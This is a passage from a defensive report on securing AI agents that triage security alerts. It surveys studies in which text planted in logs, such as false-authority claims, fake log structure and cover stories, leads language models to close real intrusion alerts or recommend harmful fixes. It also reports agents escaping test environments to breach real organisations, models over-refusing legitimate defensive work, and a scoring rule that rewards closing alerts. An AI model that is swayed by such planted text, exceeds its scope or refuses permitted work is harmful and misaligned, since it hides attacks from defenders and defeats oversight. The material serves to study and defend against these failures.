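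New defences also lead to new attacks. Alexander, in *Misuse Cases Help to Elicit Non-Functional Requirements*, compares the process to a game in which each side plans for the other's best move. A driver locks the car, a thief breaks in and bypasses the ignition, and the manufacturer adds a lock to the transmission. The company's new requirement would stop the fraudster from using wrong passwords, but not from buying the clerk's real password and signing in once. The agent would then be right to disable the account, and the fraudster would still get what they wanted. Van Lamsweerde leaves open when this cycle should end.

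### Case three: the agent isolates the wrong machines

| Field | Case |
|---|---|
| Actor | The company's IT team, which intends no harm; no attacker |
| Access | The IT team's normal permission to install software |
| Prerequisites | The agent can't see the list of planned software changes; nothing limits how many laptops it may isolate |
| Trigger | The SIEM raises alerts about an unfamiliar program on 140 laptops |
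| Steps | The IT team installs a new remote-support program overnight. The program contacts an outside address, as some malware does. The agent judges the first laptop infected and records this in its notes. It then relies on the notes, together with matching log entries, to isolate the other 139. |
| Harmful result | 140 people can't work for most of the morning, and the IT team can't use its new program to help them |
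| Rule broken | No specific limit, although the isolations don't serve the agent's purpose |
| Signs | A sudden jump in isolations; every laptop received the program from the company's own installation server |
| Requirement | After isolating five laptops within an hour, the agent must ask an analyst before isolating more |

All 140 laptops were in the inventory, and the company's logs did show the program contacting an outside address. The agent stayed within its permissions, and no outsider had written the evidence it used, but it misunderstood what that evidence meant. In Siu and colleagues' terms, its actions failed to serve its authorised task.

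### Does an abuse case need an attacker?

Case three fits the wording of Fox and McDermott's definition, which requires harm but doesn't mention intent. But the rest of their method assumes an attacker. They ask what the actor hopes to achieve and which privilege the actor abuses, and in case three nobody wants the harm or abuses a privilege. Sindre and Opdahl's later definition, which Røstad quotes, is clearer because it covers a misuser who causes harm "either intentionally or inadvertently".

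Other writers use separate names for cases that describe accidents. Alexander suggests "failure cases" for hazards such as faulty brakes or icy roads, and draws the weather as a hostile actor because people are good at thinking about hostile intentions. Faily and Fléchais (2016) write "misusability cases", in which design decisions make a system hard to use and so lead people to misuse it. Van Deursen and Cannegieter use "confuse cases" for mistakes by confused users. The last two don't quite fit case three, because there the agent makes the mistake rather than its users.

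Accidents and attacks are best kept apart when judging how likely they are. Van Lamsweerde calls any condition that prevents a goal an obstacle, and calls it an anti-goal if an attacker wants it. A condition O is an obstacle to a goal G if O and D, the known facts about the system's surroundings, together imply that G fails, while D alone doesn't rule out O. Intent plays no part in this definition, but it can completely change an estimate of likelihood. Van Lamsweerde's example is several planes crashing into neighbouring buildings at almost the same time. An analyst who considers only accidents would call this extremely unlikely, whereas one who considers terrorists might not. For case three, the company can look up how often it installs new software, but it has no comparable record to predict when a fraudster will choose to attack.

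Even so, leaving case three out would hide a weakness that attackers could use. The missing limit on isolations would also help an outsider who tricked many employees into installing a harmless program that looks like malware. If the company wrote only cases one and two, it would improve its rules on evidence and might never notice that the agent could isolate every laptop. Fernandez and colleagues similarly don't distinguish between deliberate and accidental errors. The extra account at the investment company could result from a dishonest manager or from an error in the customer's information. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* recommends checking whether agents stay within their limits under normal, erroneous and adversarial conditions, but a list of attacks covers only adversarial conditions.

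The company should therefore keep case three and mark it "no attacker". Not every mistake needs a case, though. The agent's honest error about the web scan was a single wrong verdict, which belongs in its error rate. In case three, most of the harm comes from repeating one wrong verdict 139 times, and a limit can stop the repetition even if the agent never detects its mistake. The limit needs its own abuse case, because an attacker could provoke five false isolations and infect a sixth laptop while the agent waits for an analyst.

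## Can text planted in the evidence make an agent miss an attack?

In case one, an outsider writes a false explanation into a browser name, and the agent closes the alert about a real intrusion. Two studies from 2026 tested this, and in both, planted text made language models miss attacks. Plausible claims about the activity worked much better than plain orders to ignore it. Both studies used artificial logs, and one found that models also miss many attacks without planted text.

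### Four classes of planted text

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, assume an attacker with no account who can only send traffic to a company's public services. The attacker knows that a language model will read the logs but doesn't know its instructions. The researchers generated log entries for six kinds of attack, such as password guessing and attempts to run database commands through a website. They then added text to one field that an attacker could write. They tested four classes of text:

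- Plain commands tell the model to disregard its instructions and call the entry harmless.
- False authority is a claim to speak for the security team.
- Imitated structure copies the marks that end a log entry and adds a fake verdict.
- Disguised commands look like encoded data.

The model was gpt-4o-mini, an older, small OpenAI model. It labelled each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. It had no tools, so it couldn't look anything up or take action.

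Pandey and Bhujang compared four set-ups, one of which had no defence. Structured prompting put each field between labelled tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. Filtering added a program that removed suspicious phrases. Restricted output used structured prompting without the filter and forced the answer into a fixed form, such as one of three labels.

Each combination of text, task and defence was tested on 120 malicious log entries. A planted text succeeded if the model labelled an attack benign or recommended doing nothing about it. In a summary, it succeeded if the model obeyed the text, left out the attack or called the activity benign when the log showed otherwise. The table shows the success rates of the two classes of planted text that worked best.

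| Task | Planted text | No defence | Structured prompting | Filtering | Restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

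Disguised commands never worked. Plain commands affected up to 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations but never changed a label. Every malicious entry contained planted text, so the study has no unaltered attacks for comparison. But the model labelled no attack with either kind of command as benign, which suggests that it could recognise these attacks and that false authority caused most of the 68%.

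Adding defences to structured prompting didn't further reduce the success of false authority on labels. The margin of error is 7 to 9 percentage points, so the difference between 15% and 22% could be chance, but the rise to 33% under restricted output is probably real. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forced choice between two labels pushes doubtful cases towards "benign", but this doesn't quite fit their description of the method, which lists three labels, including "suspicious".

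They also report that average attack success fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with restricted output. This average makes the defence look stronger than it is because it includes two attack classes that rarely work, which a sensible attacker would avoid. Against restricted output, the most effective class still succeeded on 33% of labels, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations.

### Why summaries were more exposed

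Planted text can influence a summary in more ways than it can influence a label, which is a single decision. To write a summary, the model has to choose which evidence matters, what to leave out and how to express doubt, and planted text can affect each choice. Planted text that imitates the input's structure can also make the log appear to end with a verdict that someone has already reached.

The damage is also harder to notice. Imitated structure succeeded in 96% of undefended summaries, yet Pandey and Bhujang counted none with an explicit benign label. Instead, the model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Software that searched only for benign labels would miss nearly all of these failures. The count may be slightly too low, since the one example they print does describe the attack as benign.

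The scoring explains part of the difference between labels and summaries, because a summary can fail in more ways. But disguised commands scored zero on summaries under the same rules, so the scoring alone can't explain a rate of 96%.

A summary in the agent's case notes that understates an attack could mislead both an analyst and the agent. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* demonstrates a related problem. A consultant planted plain instructions in web and sign-in logs, and three unnamed models gave a false source address in their summaries. One also named an innocent payroll computer as the source. The paper reports single successes and gives no count of failures, so it shows that plain instructions can alter summaries but not how often they do.

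### A simulated analyst that got it wrong

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a simple program whose success rates they based on earlier papers on prompt injection. It makes the same decisions every time and costs nothing to run, so it is useful for checking test software. They compared its predictions with the results from gpt-4o-mini.

The program predicted that plain commands would suppress 92% of undefended labels, but the real figure was zero. Earlier papers had found such commands effective, but the newer model resisted them. For imitated structure in undefended summaries, the program predicted 95% success and the real rate was 96%, but it underestimated how well this class would work against the defences. Its average error was 30 percentage points for labels, 27 for summaries and 22 for recommendations. The correlation between predicted and real rates was only 0.22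 for labels, where 1 would be perfect.

A company therefore can't safely use success rates from old papers to assess a new agent. This also applies to Pandey and Bhujang's rates, which come from one model at one time. They recommend repeating the tests whenever the model or its instructions change.

### Attacks that models miss unaided

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a single-author preprint, Canale (2026) tested newer models and followed attacks from the logs to the analysts. The tests used a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems, with 35 kinds of log, 26 types of attack and plenty of harmless activity that looked suspicious, such as engineers using emergency access during a real incident. The design tested comes from an essay that Canale also wrote.

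In this design, ordinary software combines weak signals into alerts. The model receives an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background facts such as a person's job and usual working hours. Its instructions are to treat every field as untrusted data. If it classifies the alert as benign with at least 70% confidence, the alert closes.

Canale counts an attack as erased only if the model closes every alert about it. In the main test, the software raised alerts about 39 of 73 attacks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, erased 17 of the 39 (44%), and the larger Gemini 4 erased 12 (31%). Both also removed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about 3, so a team that looked only at the length of its alert queue would think the model was working very well.

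In this test, about a tenth of the log fields that attackers could write to contained planted commands, but a separate test described below found that such commands made almost no difference. Every event the models cited existed, so checking their citations would not have caught these mistakes.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, found a similar problem without planting any text. They replayed recorded logs through a working SIEM and tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning. The agents missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of 225 attack-related alerts. They often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless, and four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which their searches found nothing. Asking an agent to review its own verdict made the results worse. One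 version corrected 16 errors but introduced 79 new ones.

These rates exaggerate the harm, because 220 of the 225 alerts came from someone scanning a website for pages or weaknesses. Closing such an alert may do little damage if the scan failed. The rates also depend heavily on the agent's design. Another agent that Tsegai and colleagues built on the same model missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts. In that agent, a separate part challenged each proposed verdict, and dismissing an alert required stronger evidence than escalating it.

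### Commands and cover stories

Models miss attacks even without planted text, so a test of its effect needs to compare each attack with an identical one without it. Canale made this comparison using fixed strings, mostly plain commands but also a fake tool call. Even with a string in every field the attacker could write, Flash-Lite closed only one case because of the text, and it kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of the text and became more suspicious. The commands may have helped the defenders slightly, but the numbers are small and about 10% of verdicts changed between the paired runs anyway.

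Fixed strings are a weak test, because a real attacker can revise whatever fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows that adaptive attacks of this kind bypass defences against prompt injection more generally. Canale therefore had a second language model play the attacker. The model wrote text for the fields an intruder would control, such as a program's name or the reason given for using emergency access, then saw the verdict and tried again if the case stayed open.

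Flash-Lite closed 19 of 46 attacks without any planted text. Planted text got it to close 22% of the remaining 27 on the attacker's first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 was more resistant, closing 4 of 28 attacks without planted text and 17% of the other 24 on the attacker's first attempt. The figure was still 17% after four attempts, but a spending limit cut the Gemini 4 test short.

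The successful texts presented the activity as authorised debugging, routine maintenance or a health check, sometimes with an invented ticket number, and contained no instructions to the model. Telling a model to treat every field as data doesn't prevent this, because the model can follow that rule and still believe a false explanation. The company's evidence rule would help more, since the agent would have to find the ticket in the company's own records before relying on it.

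The 56% calls for caution because more than 80% of attempts led the models to call the activity malicious, and a real intruder seldom sees the verdict. Someone experimenting on a live system would probably draw attention, unlike someone practising on a private copy.

The other is chance. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of changing the verdict, at least one of eight would succeed 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), whatever the text contained. Chance alone doesn't explain the result, because the attempts weren't independent, some random changes would have favoured the defenders, and 22% success at the first attempt is well above 10%. But Canale reports no comparison with harmless rewordings, so it's unclear how much of the later success came from the stories.

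### Training a model on past alerts

A company might try to prevent missed attacks by training its own model. Canale tried this with Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough to run on a company's own hardware. The model first went through supervised training on alerts labeled with the correct verdicts. Then, in reinforcement learning, it produced several answers to each alert, and a scoring rule rewarded the better ones.

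To test the model on unfamiliar attacks, Canale left ten attack types out of the training. After one pass through the training data, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about those types. All six runs of reinforcement learning raised that rate, to between 43% and 86%, while a second pass of supervised training instead lowered it to 13%. For familiar attacks, the rate rose from 11% to between 14% and 34% after reinforcement learning, or fell to 2% after the second supervised pass.

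The scoring rule may explain this. Closing an alert earned 1 point if it was a false alarm and lost 1 point if it was an attack. Sending it to an analyst earned nothing for a false alarm and half a point for an attack. If p is the probability of an attack, the average scores are:

- closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- sending to an analyst: 0.5p

Closing the alert scores higher whenever p, the probability of an attack, is below 0.4. A model that estimated a 35% chance of an attack would therefore score higher by closing the alert, which few security teams would want.

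Canale treats this as a hypothesis. Raising the penalty for closing an alert about a real attack from 1 to 5 should have made the model close an alert only when the probability of an attack was below about 0.15. But the error rate on unfamiliar attacks fell from 57% to 43% in one run and rose from 68% to 70% in the other. The training method may partly explain this, because it rescales each answer's score relative to the others in its group. If a group contains only closures and referrals to an analyst, the rescaling cancels out the larger penalty.

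Reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16% when the training covered every attack type, so the experiment doesn't show that it always harms triage. However, Canale ran that version only once. The test on unfamiliar attacks was also narrow, since most of its 83 alerts concerned a single type, the use of emergency access without an incident. But a company that tested its model only on familiar attacks could easily miss a failure like this.

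### A policy that decides before the model

Canale recommends setting limits on which alerts the model can close before it reads any of the evidence. Rare, severe signals go straight to analysts, as does any alert the software gives a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model judges the rest and can close an alert only if it states at least 90% confidence. The software also links each person to their devices, accounts and programs, so one attack often raises several alerts.

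Canale ran this pipeline on three simulated worlds containing 209 attacks. The software detected 127 of them (61%), and the other 82 never raised an alert for the model to judge. Of the detected attacks, 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided. The other 25 depended on the model, and Gemini 4 dismissed none of them, so all 127 reached analysts. Gemini 4 also cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

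Gemini 4 still wrongly closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. Without the limits on closing, it would have missed four attacks entirely. Better detection made a larger difference. On one of the worlds, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks with simpler software and 67% with software that linked people, devices and programs.

The pipeline did slightly worse on three new worlds that Canale generated after fixing the design. It kept 57% of attacks there, and Gemini 4 erased four. It did far worse on attack types that nobody had considered when tuning the detection rules. In the original three worlds, it caught 14 of 81 such attacks (17%), compared with 113 of 128 familiar ones (88%). The software raised no alert about most of the unfamiliar attacks, so the model wasn't responsible for this gap.

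Canale also ran the adaptive attacker against the pipeline. It tried to erase seven attacks and failed each time, though it twice got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert. Zero successes in seven is encouraging but still compatible with a true success rate of about one in three. An eighth attack needed no planted text, because Gemini 4 gave a different verdict when Canale reran the case.

Like the company's authority table, this policy leaves decisions about attacks that look minor to the model, so the slow intruder in case one might still get past. The simulation may also overstate how well the pipeline works, because every simulated system keeps complete logs, which makes it easier to connect an attack's traces and raise several alerts about it.

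### What the two studies have in common

Both studies found that plain commands rarely make the model miss an attack and that text that makes the activity sound approved works better. Warning the model that fields contain untrusted data didn't solve the problem in either study. Pandey and Bhujang's successful texts claimed authority and included the verdict the model should give, whereas Canale's were cover stories that left the model to draw its own conclusion.

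Their success rates can't be compared directly, because the experiments measured different things.

| | Pandey and Bhujang | Canale, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model | gpt-4o-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 |
| What the model reads | One log entry | An alert, up to 25 events and background facts |
| Planted text | Fixed, in one field | Revised after each failure, in any field the attacker controls |
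| Success | A benign label, a misleading summary or advice to do nothing | A closed case that the model had kept open without the text |
| Sample | 120 malicious entries per combination | 27 attacks for Flash-Lite and 24 for Gemini 4 |

The 68% for false authority is a share of single log entries after one attempt, while the 56% for Flash-Lite is a share of the attacks it hadn't already missed, after up to eight attempts.

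*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models with 2,569 planted entries and reported an average success rate of 83.4% without special defences. With several layers of defence, 8.4% still succeeded. These figures combine hiding an attack with other goals, such as creating false alarms and leaking information, so they don't measure how often planted text hides an attack.

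Planted text also has to reach the model, and neither Pandey and Bhujang nor Canale sent theirs through a commercial SIEM, which might shorten or drop some fields. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's conference poster from Salesforce, describes a test of which fields reach the model intact in a real company's systems, but its abstract gives no rates. LevelBlue checked one early step and found that Windows recorded all 240 characters that a consultant had typed into the user name and domain of a failed sign-in, which is more than enough space for a cover story.

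## Can an agent be led into harmful action, or reach it unaided?

Text planted in logs can make an agent take harmful action, as well as miss an attack. The main evidence for such induced action comes from agents that repair IT systems, not from security agents. In about nine out of ten attempts, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, 2026, first posted in August 2025) led such agents to choose a remedy that weakened the system. Agents can also do damage without being deceived, by containing the wrong machine, going beyond their scope or refusing to help.

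### A false diagnosis with a harmful remedy

When a website starts failing, an IT repair agent reads the logs and performance figures, looks for the cause, and proposes or applies a fix. The attacker in this study has no account, can't see the logs and doesn't know which model the agent uses. The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker examines the public website to learn what software it runs, then picks a change that would make it easier to break into.
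2. An automated tool sends many faulty requests, with planted text in every field that the server might record. Servers usually log errors in detail to help engineers, so causing errors is a reliable way to get text into the logs.
3. The burst of errors raises an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent reads the planted text, accepts it, and proposes or makes the change. The attacker then exploits the weakness.

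The planted text contains a plausible cause for the errors and a matching remedy, but no instruction to abandon the task. The agent's job is to find a cause and a fix, and the text lets it do so with very little effort. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking, after the way AI systems sometimes take a shortcut to a reward instead of doing the intended work.

The attacks targeted three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. The tests used two agent designs, each with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The agents could read logs and run commands. The attacker wanted them to install software from an untrusted source, return to an older version with a known flaw, or weaken a security setting. Each of the 36 combinations ran five times.

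| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful remedy | Older version 93%, untrusted source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

The reported average is 90%, although the 20 reported failures in 180 attempts would make it 89%. The hotel site was the hardest target because its logs kept only the web addresses that visitors requested, and encoding those addresses garbled the text. GPT-4.1 identified the text as not belonging in a log more often than GPT-4o did. Both models are now old, so these results don't show how a current model would perform.

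An attempt counted as a success if the agent's final remedy matched the attacker's, whether the agent carried it out or only recommended it. So where a person has to approve changes, the 90% is the rate of bad recommendations, not of compromised systems. But approval may offer less protection than it seems to, because the agents often added true details that weren't in the planted text, such as the exact version of the server software. A reviewer who found the version number correct might trust the rest. Pasquini and colleagues raise this concern but report no test with human reviewers.

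The applications also had no faults of their own. Every error came from the attacker's requests, so the correct diagnosis was that someone was sending bad requests. In a real outage, the agent would have a genuine cause to find instead of the false one, which could make the attack harder. The attack didn't depend on the alert, however. When agents ran on a schedule instead, it still succeeded in 11 of 15 attempts against Flash with GPT-4.1, the more resistant pairing.

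Plain commands failed here, much as they did when attackers tried to hide an intrusion. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten stock commands on the combination that had been easiest to attack, and none worked. The agent recognised about half of them as malicious. Prompt-injection detectors from Microsoft and Meta missed all of the false diagnoses, and a research tool called DataSentinel caught 15%. These detectors look for text meant to take control of a model, whereas a false diagnosis resembles a note from an engineer.

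### Taking outsiders' text out of the logs

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. Before the agent goes into service, a tool sends a harmless marker through every entry point it can find, then searches the logs for the marker to identify where an outsider could write. A language model then drafts a template for each kind of log entry, showing which part to remove.

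In operation, ordinary software replaces the hidden part with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user name appeared in forty errors. Engineers keep the original logs.

When the attacks ran again with this defence in place, none succeeded. This is less surprising given that the defence finds the fields to hide with the same tool that the attack uses to plant its text. Any field the tool overlooked would have been neither attacked nor hidden. Pasquini and colleagues accept that the protection is only as complete as the search for entry points. They add that some logs may have no regular structure for a template to match, and that the defence does not cover other inputs, such as a malicious tool installed for the agent.

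They also tested whether the defence made the agent worse at repairs when there was no attack, running 12 tasks three times each with and without it. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it. But it failed five of the tasks every time in both conditions, so only the other seven could have shown a drop in performance. The faults were also internal, such as a wrongly configured port, and an engineer could diagnose them without reading anything a visitor wrote.

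A security agent can't do without outsiders' text so easily. If someone tries to run a database command through a website, the command may appear in the requested web address. An agent that saw only "Page#12" in place of the address couldn't recognise the attack. The company in the running example could probably hide the browser name for most alerts, but hiding the requested page or the body of a reported email would make the agent much worse at its job.

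### From repair agents to security agents

Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to transfer readily to agents in security operations, which read similar logs in a similar loop. They leave testing this to future research.

An outsider could probably reach the company's alert-handling agent by the same route. The outsider can cause errors, the server records some of the outsider's text with them, and the errors raise an alert that starts the agent.

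The success rates may not apply to the company's agent. The repair agents could run almost any command, while the company's agent has a short list of actions and couldn't follow advice to install old software. Its work also involves attackers, which may make it less likely to trust odd text in a log. But an attacker could tailor a false diagnosis to a security agent's task too. The attacker could blame a healthy laptop or an innocent employee's account and suggest containing it, which the agent has permission to do.

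The company's evidence rule would help only if the supporting fact bears on the diagnosis itself. In these experiments, the server had recorded real errors, but they didn't show what had caused them. An agent could satisfy a careless reading of the rule by treating "there are many errors" as confirmation of a stranger's explanation, and still do what the attacker wanted.

### Earlier defences that attackers could turn around

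Automatic defences had this problem long before language models. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) examined systems that watch network traffic for signs of attack. Some could respond on their own by closing a connection or telling a router to block an address.

An attacker can forge the sender's address on some kinds of traffic. Ptacek and Newsham argue that an attacker could use this to make an attack appear to come from a machine the organisation needs, such as its DNS server. The system would then cut off that machine. A system that blocks all traffic from an address could do much more harm this way than one that only closes single connections. Routers also have limited room for blocking rules, so an attacker could fill the list with forged addresses and leave no room for a real attacker's address.

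Researchers later designed defences that wrote their own blocking rules. Whenever a new worm (a program that spreads by itself) appeared, these systems would generate a signature, a pattern for recognising the attack. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) described how an attacker could manipulate such a system into denying service to the network it protects. They named this the allergy attack because the defence reacts against something harmless. Machine-learning researchers already knew of similar problems, and Chung and Mok aimed to demonstrate the practical effect on intrusion defences.

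Virus scanners have a comparable weakness. *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, a 2016 study of four commercial scanners, showed that an attacker could work out some of the signatures a scanner uses and insert them into harmless content. The scanner, which can delete or block files, would then remove a user's data. Only 8% of the signatures the researchers derived matched patterns that more than one scanner detected, so an attacker could choose content that one scanner would block and another would let through.

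In all these cases, an outsider could produce something that triggered a powerful response, without having to invent a convincing story. Case two, in which a fraudster gets a clerk's account disabled, combines the old method of staging events (the failed sign-ins) with the new one of supplying a false explanation (the email). Hiding outsiders' text from the agent would deal with the email but leave the failed sign-ins in the log.

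A language model could in principle do better than the older systems because it can check whether an event makes sense. For example, it might detect that hundreds of sign-ins failed and none succeeded. None of these studies tested this ability.

### Defensive actions that go wrong by themselves

Case three showed how an agent might isolate 140 healthy laptops with no attacker involved. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, observed several defensive actions backfiring. Their cyber range, a practice network for security exercises, had 37 virtual machines, simulated staff who sent emails and opened files, and an automated attacker that had two hours to break in. The defender could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

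Of the three defending programs, none of which was a language model, one followed a fixed rule and responded to every alert. The other two had learned in a simulation through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and one of them had trained with some false and missing alerts.

The first version of the block action stopped the blocked machine from sending alerts to the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer see what happened on the machine it was trying to contain. Nyberg and colleagues report this as an anecdote and didn't measure its effects, but any agent that isolates computers could make the same mistake if the isolation also cuts off monitoring. The agent might then take the lack of alerts as a sign that the threat had gone.

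They also report dropping an action that deleted user accounts, because the attacker usually took over a machine's main administrator account and deleting that account broke the machine. Some commands failed to run, but the software treated them as successful.

Their measured results concern the cost of unnecessary action. Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). At each step, the cost was:

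cost = the sum of (C + I) over machines the attacker controls + the sum of A over machines the defender has shut down

Blocking a machine carried half the penalty of shutting it down. The payroll server was rated C = 2, I = 5 and A = 5, so the penalty per step was 7 points while the attacker controlled it, 5 while it was shut down and 2.5 while it was blocked. With a step every 30 seconds, shutting it down needlessly at the start would add a penalty of about 1,200 points over two hours (5 × 240).

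The table shows average costs with simulated staff at work. The focused attacker went directly for the payroll server, while the exploring attacker chose its targets more randomly.

| Defender | Focused attacker: total cost | Part due to defensive actions | Exploring attacker: total cost | Part due to defensive actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action at all | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 8,046 | 12,157 | 10,107 |
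| Trained agent | 13,205 | 11,770 | 14,270 | 12,456 |
| Agent trained with false and missing alerts | 5,812 | 4,157 | 8,597 | 5,565 |
| People | 2,956 | 815 | 2,875 | 1,069 |

Every automated defender restricted the focused attacker, but shut down or blocked so many machines that the total harm was greater than with no defender at all. False alerts were a large part of the problem. With the fixed rule defending against this attacker, total harm was about twice as high when the simulated staff were working as when the network was otherwise quiet.

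Nyberg and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can beat the fixed rule, but only one of their two trained agents did so. The people did best against the exploring attacker, mainly because they ignored false alerts, but there were only five of them. The ranking also depends on the ratings, which penalised downtime heavily. An organisation that cared more about secrecy than about staying online might prefer the aggressive defenders.

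Language models might judge alerts more like the people did, but they also struggle with false alarms. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender that combines fixed rules with a language model. When a model received raw SIEM data, its precision fell to 3.8%, so fewer than one in 25 of the threats it flagged were real. The system therefore condenses the data into a short list of suspicious signs before the model sees it.

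They also point out that an agent can cause damage even when its verdict is correct. Suppose an intruder has stolen the password of the main administrator account for a company's whole Windows network. Resetting the password could break services and scheduled tasks that may have it stored, and nobody can reliably list them all in advance. The team also needs that account to recover the network. Boboila and colleagues conclude that no automated system can safely reset the password during an attack. The agent can restrict the account but must then hand the problem to a person, which fits the company's decision to require approval for administrator accounts.

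### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, news emerged that AI agents had attacked real organisations during tests their developers had meant to contain. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into its production systems. OpenAI then found that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a security test. According to Boboila and colleagues, the agents escaped the isolated test environment, obtained cloud credentials and moved into internal systems over a weekend.

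Anthropic disclosed three further incidents on 30 July. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April.

These agents were being tested on their ability to attack, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often a defensive agent would leave its scope. They do show that an agent may go well beyond what its operators intended when the technical limits are weaker than the operators believe. An alert-handling agent could do something similar on a smaller scale. If its login worked on a supplier's systems, it might follow an intruder there and disable an account that doesn't belong to the company. The company's authority table covers only its own devices and staff, but that limit protects the supplier only if the login and the network enforce it.

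### When the model refuses

An agent can also fail by declining to act. Developers train language models to refuse requests that could help criminals, but defenders often have to ask about the same things as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these refusals hinder defenders. It examined how three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) responded to 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers.

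The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system (change its settings to make it more secure), 34.3% of those to analyse malware, 18.9% of those to respond to incidents and none of those about log analysis. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of other requests.

Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention from the first group, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers make them too. This could be a problem for a security agent, whose instructions may well describe it as authorised to investigate attacks. But the students made these claims in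 their own messages, and a model may treat an operator's standing instructions differently.

The 43.8% figure is probably too high. The researchers counted refusals with software that searched for certain phrases, including warnings about anything "potentially malicious". A helpful answer about blocking potentially malicious traffic would count as a refusal, and such phrases are likely to be common in advice on hardening. In a check of 200 responses, the software counted 50% as refusals and human reviewers counted 35%. Those responses evidently included far more refusals than the full set, so the check can't be used to correct the figure for hardening. Some requests were also less clearly defensive than others, such as one student's request for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network.

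Even a much lower rate would matter for an agent, because nobody may notice the refusal. A student who gets one can reword the question, try another model or do the work by hand, but an agent may pass the refusal to its next step like any other text. Suppose the company's agent reads the logs, correctly decides that a laptop is infected, and then asks a model how to contain the malware. If the model refuses and the software doesn't check for this, the agent could move on to its case note and record the incident as handled. A vague answer would be even harder to catch, because it looks like finished work. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently in this way, but they studied single questions and answers and didn't measure it.

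An attacker might also provoke refusals on purpose by filling the evidence with text that a model is likely to refuse to process. None of these experiments tested this. BlueSTAR's fixed rules are a partial safeguard. They keep responding if the model's provider refuses to process material from an incident, but they cover only known kinds of attack. The company's agent has no such rules, so its software would have to recognise a refusal, keep the alert open and send it to an analyst.

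## How is an attack tree built from manipulation to failure?

The experiments described so far each tested part of an attack, such as whether planted text changes a model's verdict. An attack tree shows how those parts combine into a failure. To build one, the analyst asks what would bring about the outcome at the root, and then asks the same about each answer. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of opening a safe. A thief could pick the lock, cut through the door or learn the combination. To learn the combination, the thief could find it written down or get it from the owner.

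### Choosing the root

Shostack (2014) explains in the chapter *Attack Trees* that the root of an attack tree can be an attacker's goal, a problem state or a system component. He recommends using an attacker's goal or a high-impact action. The consultant Schneider warns that a root like "attacker compromises the agent" leads to a tree that is still vague three levels down. He writes each goal as a short story that names a person, what they want and what harm follows. The story for case one might read: "As a data thief, I want the alert about my intrusion closed, so that I can keep copying customer records."

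This format works less well for accidents. Schneider thinks a story without a person behind it is usually just a worry, which would rule out case three, where the agent isolates 140 healthy laptops. Van hamme and colleagues do build trees for accidents, using the same structure but replacing deliberate manipulation with an unexpected error by the model.

The company therefore chooses a problem state that either an attack or an accident could cause: a real intrusion alert is closed and nobody looks at it within 24 hours. The company sets the 24-hour limit so that the state can be tested.

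The theft of customer records is an impact attached to the root of the tree, not a further step. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) takes this approach in its trees for a healthcare assistant, where everything below the root describes how the attacker gets there.

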